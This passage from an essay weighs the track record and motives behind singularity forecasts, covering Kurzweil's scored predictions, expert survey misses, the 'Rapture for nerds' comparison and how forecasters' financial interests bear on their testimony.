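Neither side does well, but the totals don't show which side is better, because they depend on which predictions were chosen. Easy predictions also raise anyone's score. A sceptic who had predicted every year since 1993 that superhuman intelligence would not arrive that year would have been right 33 times in a row by the end of 2025, whether or not a singularity was about to happen.

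In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and scored 127 of them, or 86 per cent, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later asked volunteers to rate the same forecasts, and only a little over 40 per cent of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". When he repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of them as false. Many of the forecasts are loosely worded, so their scores depend partly on how generous the rater is.

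Most of these forecasts concern computers and consumer products. Even if all of them had come true, they would show only that Kurzweil could extrapolate trends, not that the trends lead to a discontinuity. His many misses weaken the case for his 2045 date for the singularity, because he used the same method to reach it. The forecast most worth following is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, because many experts thought it absurdly early when he made it and it no longer looks that way.

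Allen and Greaves may still be right to doubt that a singularity will arrive by 2045, but one of the reasons AI Impacts lists for their view has not held up. They thought AI research was not improving exponentially, but METR's time horizon has grown at least exponentially since 2019.

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey underestimated AI's progress on work that a computer can check and overestimated its progress on manual work. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots missed that date.

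This pattern supports the view that slow physical tasks will hold back the wider economy. The underestimates on benchmarks are also evidence that sceptical forecasters expected too little progress, but they don't show that progress is accelerating. A forecaster who expects an annual gain of 20 per cent will keep underestimating a quantity that doubles every year, even if its growth rate never changes.

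### The Rapture for nerds

Some critics think the forecasts express a religious hope. They call the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase from a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod. Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take believers up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan used the phrase in the special report that carried Nordmann's essay, and called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

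Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made this comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect God to replace it soon with a perfect one, and look forward to living there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In their books, ageing and forgetful bodies take the place of the corrupt world, evolution takes the place of God, and people become immortal by moving their minds into machines.

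The resemblance is real, but it is strongest in the authors he chose. Vinge thought the singularity might well end in human extinction. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027 and describes himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Religious apocalypses are frightening too, so the comparison could still hold, but if it fits both hopeful and fearful predictions, it would fit almost any prediction of a great change.

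The writer Kevin Kelly suggested that people tend to predict that the singularity will come just in time to save them from death. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared a collection of AI predictions with the predictors' ages and found no sign of this tendency. Another test is whether people change their dates in response to evidence. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and his followers moved the date to October after nothing happened. AI researchers moved their dates 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared and without any deadline having passed. That looks more like a response to evidence, though it could also have been an overreaction.

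Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make a more careful argument in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012). A fideist believes without asking for proof. They compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as an event that is important, unseen and distant in time, and find that believers have neither a sound argument nor observations to support it. They conclude that believers have no good reason to expect a singularity, though they don't rule one out.

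That was a fair criticism of many believers in 2012. Since then, METR and others have measured AI speeding up AI research, so part of the claim now has some evidence. The further claim that this speedup will lead to runaway acceleration still depends mostly on models whose key parameters nobody knows well.

### Who gains from a forecast

A religious origin would not make the belief false, and neither would Nordmann's point about experts who trust one another. August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and the dream doesn't count against it.

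How people came to hold a belief affects how much weight their testimony deserves. Suppose we think an intelligence explosion has a 25 per cent chance, and an expert then tells us to expect one. If experts are three times as likely to say this when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, our estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If this expert would say it in either case, out of faith or for money, our estimate should stay at 25 per cent rather than fall, because the prediction is not evidence for or against an explosion.

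The argument from interests is therefore a reason not to rely on company statements, but not a reason to reject the hypothesis itself. AI companies raise huge sums from investors who hope for dramatic progress, and Geraci thought that apocalyptic promises already helped robotics researchers win money and prestige. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. The interview series she appears in is also a poor sample, since its makers found people through their own contacts and those with something to say were most likely to agree.

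Warnings from people who have left AI companies are harder to dismiss as marketing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he added, "This is not a marketing stunt". He no longer had a job to protect, though the post did bring him attention, with 24 million views. His post is evidence that his former colleagues sincerely hold this belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

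We also should not count every warning as a separate opinion. If ten people have formed their views by talking to one another, hearing from all ten adds little to hearing from two or three. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world in which Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company for access.

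Sceptics have interests too. Huang, who calls talk of a singularity "made up", sells chips and could lose customers if rules on AI became stricter. Paul Allen had spent $100 million to found an institute for brain science, so he had a reason to say that the brain needed decades more research. Selmer Bringsjord has argued since the early 1990s that people are not machines, a view that would be harder to defend if machines could do everything people can. Academics may not want to believe that the most important work has moved to companies with far more computing power. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong, but anyone who sets aside Anthropic's forecasts because of its investors should also set aside Huang's.
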